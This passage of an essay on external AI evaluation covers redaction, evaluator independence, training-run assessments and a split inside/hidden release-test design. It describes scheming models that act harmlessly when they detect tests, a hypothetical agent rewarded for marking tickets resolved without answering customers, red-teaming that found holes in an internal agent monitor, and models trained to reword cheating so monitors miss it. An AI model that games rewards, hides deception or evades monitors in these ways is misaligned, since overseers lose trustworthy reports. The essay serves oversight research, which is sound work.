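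Redaction is harder to settle because the facts that reveal a risk may also be the facts a competitor wants. On 5 November METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. For this project, which was separate from the embedded team, METR studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted some of the key findings behind its conclusions about risk, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this made the work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details could help others speed up too. That may be a good reason, but readers have to trust METR's estimate and Anthropic's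 decisions about what to redact.

Evaluators can also publish disagreements. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through automated research, and found that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, and published its original and updated reviews with an explanation of the differences.

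### Money and other kinds of dependence

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that AI companies do give METR access to their models and free use of them, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

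Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. Anthropic named Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator in September. Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. Apollo Research bars staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, but this rule can't remove a conflict that affects the whole organisation.

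An evaluator funded by donations still depends on developers for access, so if it wants to see the next model, it has a reason not to upset the company that owns it. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators have privileged access but "know that it comes at a cost". The Hugging Face report, from METR and Redwood Research, states that apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to its conclusions was removed. It also acknowledges that the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents influenced how it was drafted and edited.

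A law could weaken this dependence by making evaluation compulsory. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and AI executives signed in September 2026, includes independent evaluation but does not define it, and Trump called the accord "morally binding". Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires large developers of frontier AI to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the first US state law to require this. A company keeps some influence over a compulsory audit if it can choose the auditor.

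### Why examine the training

A scheming model secretly pursues aims its developer does not share. Apollo Research (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model is not enough to find scheming, because a model that can deceive and recognise a test could look harmless in every evaluation and behave differently afterwards.

Apollo therefore proposes training-run assessments. An outside evaluator would examine intermediate versions of the model, records of its attempts at training tasks, the rewards it received and the developer's response to warning signs. Suppose the refund agent's training program had rewarded it for marking tickets "resolved" whether or not it had answered the customer. A hidden test might miss this habit if the agent behaved well whenever it suspected a test, but the training records would show thousands of rewards for tickets it had marked "resolved" without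 answering the customer.

Apollo plans to carry out such assessments, so it has an interest in their becoming standard. The evidence that models behave differently when they notice a test is also mixed. But other work done with inside access supports the general claim that access reveals faults. In 2026 a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic. They could hardly have found these vulnerabilities by sending questions to a finished model.

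METR also argues that testing before release is not enough to manage risk, because a model can be dangerous before the public uses it. A company's own staff and agents may work with a model for months before release, and some models never go on sale.

### From access to evidence

The distinction in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) matters for all these agreements. Six people with company laptops have an opportunity to find something, but a reader also needs to know what they looked for, how much they examined and what they would have reported if the company's claims had been false.

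The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in initially had two days at OpenAI, later extended to six over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Because there was so much material, they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having significantly worse judgement than human researchers. They praised their access, which was unusually good, but conclusions based only on the first visit would have relied on incomplete records.

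Embedded evaluators have more time, but they still depend on the company to tell them what exists. An auditor can check a sample of the records against an independent source, such as the computing centre's log of training jobs. If the log lists 40 large runs and the company has supplied records for 37, the auditor can ask for the other three. Without such a list, the auditor can assess only the records the company supplies.

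### What the evaluator gives away

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes the need for secrecy on both sides, which the double-blind pilot later addressed. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) similarly look for ways to examine a model's internals that are secure for both sides. Embedding evaluators at the company largely protects the developer's secrets, since they stay on its premises and the evaluators sign binding agreements, but it makes the evaluators' own secrets harder to protect.

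An evaluator who works on the company's computers, with the company's tools, leaves traces of every search. The company's staff talk to the evaluator daily and can infer what interests the evaluator. If company employees also sat beside the embedded teams, as the Reuters report described, they would see the methods directly. A test stored on a company computer is no longer sequestered, even if nobody at the company intends to read it.

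This does little harm to some of the work. Transluce is examining OpenAI's own tests, so it has no secret tasks to protect. Searching the records of a finished training run is also fairly safe, because learning the search method afterwards cannot change what the records contain. But if the developer learns which phrases in a model's reasoning METR treats as signs of cheating, it can use the next run to train the model until those phrases disappear. The model might then cheat less, or it might cheat as often and write about it differently.

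Keeping tests outside the developer also carries security risks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

### Open inspection and a hidden release test

The two aims can be combined if different people pursue them. One team would work inside the company and examine how it builds the system. Another team, which never works there, would write the release test, store it and run it once the system is finished. For the refund agent, the procedure could look like this:

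1. The inside team reads the training records, the practice tests and the log of versions while the developer works.
2. The developer declares a version final, and the inside team records a hash of its model and harness.
3. The outside team runs its 100 hidden tasks on that version and grades them.
4. The developer learns whether the agent passed, with a general description of any failures.
5. The inside team checks that the version on sale has the recorded hash.

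Each team covers a weakness in the other's work. The inside team can confirm that the released model is the one tested. The double-blind pilot could not confirm this, and with Llama 4 the two models differed. The inside team can also inspect what the company's servers record during the test, to check that the developer keeps its promise not to store test questions. This protects the questions less than an enclave would, but more than a promise nobody can check.

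An evaluator with access to the developer's log can also count how many times the developer has attempted a test, including attempts with other testers. Suppose an agent handles 93% of refund tasks correctly on average, and passing requires at least 95 correct out of 100. The agent has about a 29% chance of passing. If the developer can try five times, each time with a new version that is no better, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is about 82%.

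Checking for contamination is harder, because the inside team would need the hidden tasks to search the training data for them. The outside team could instead cut each task into overlapping runs of 15 words and share only the hashes of those runs. The inside team would compare them with hashes of 15-word runs from the training data. The developer could not reconstruct an unfamiliar task from its hashes, though it might guess a standard phrase. The method would find exact copies but not reworded ones.

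Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but the release test also needs a barrier in the other direction, so that nobody who knows the hidden tasks works at the company. With both barriers, the test writers learn nothing from the embedded team, which knows the system's weaknesses. The embedded team could send them a short note that the company has checked for trade secrets, such as "look at refunds paid in instalments", but the company would then know one topic of the test. A person can move from the embedded team to the test team, but should not move back while the tasks are in use.

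The inside team also should not judge work it has helped fix. Goodfire's work at OpenAI includes debugging training runs, which may make the models safer, but the AI Act's rule against consultancy exists because people tend to approve of their own advice. An inside team that has suggested fixes could still report on the process while the outside team judges the result.

A release test does not cover models that a company uses internally. The outside evaluators could run hidden tasks on intermediate versions and keep the scores to themselves. If a version did something dangerous, they would have to tell the developer and then retire the tasks that revealed it.

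Parts of this arrangement already exist. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September 2026 and placed its team inside Anthropic in October. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio took OpenAI's suggestions on how to bring out the model's full abilities but kept control of its methods. In the EU, a notified body will be able to inspect the developer's data and will have to run its own tests if the developer's are inadequate. If it also ran a secret test every time, it would handle both inspection and testing, but only for some biometric systems and regulated products.
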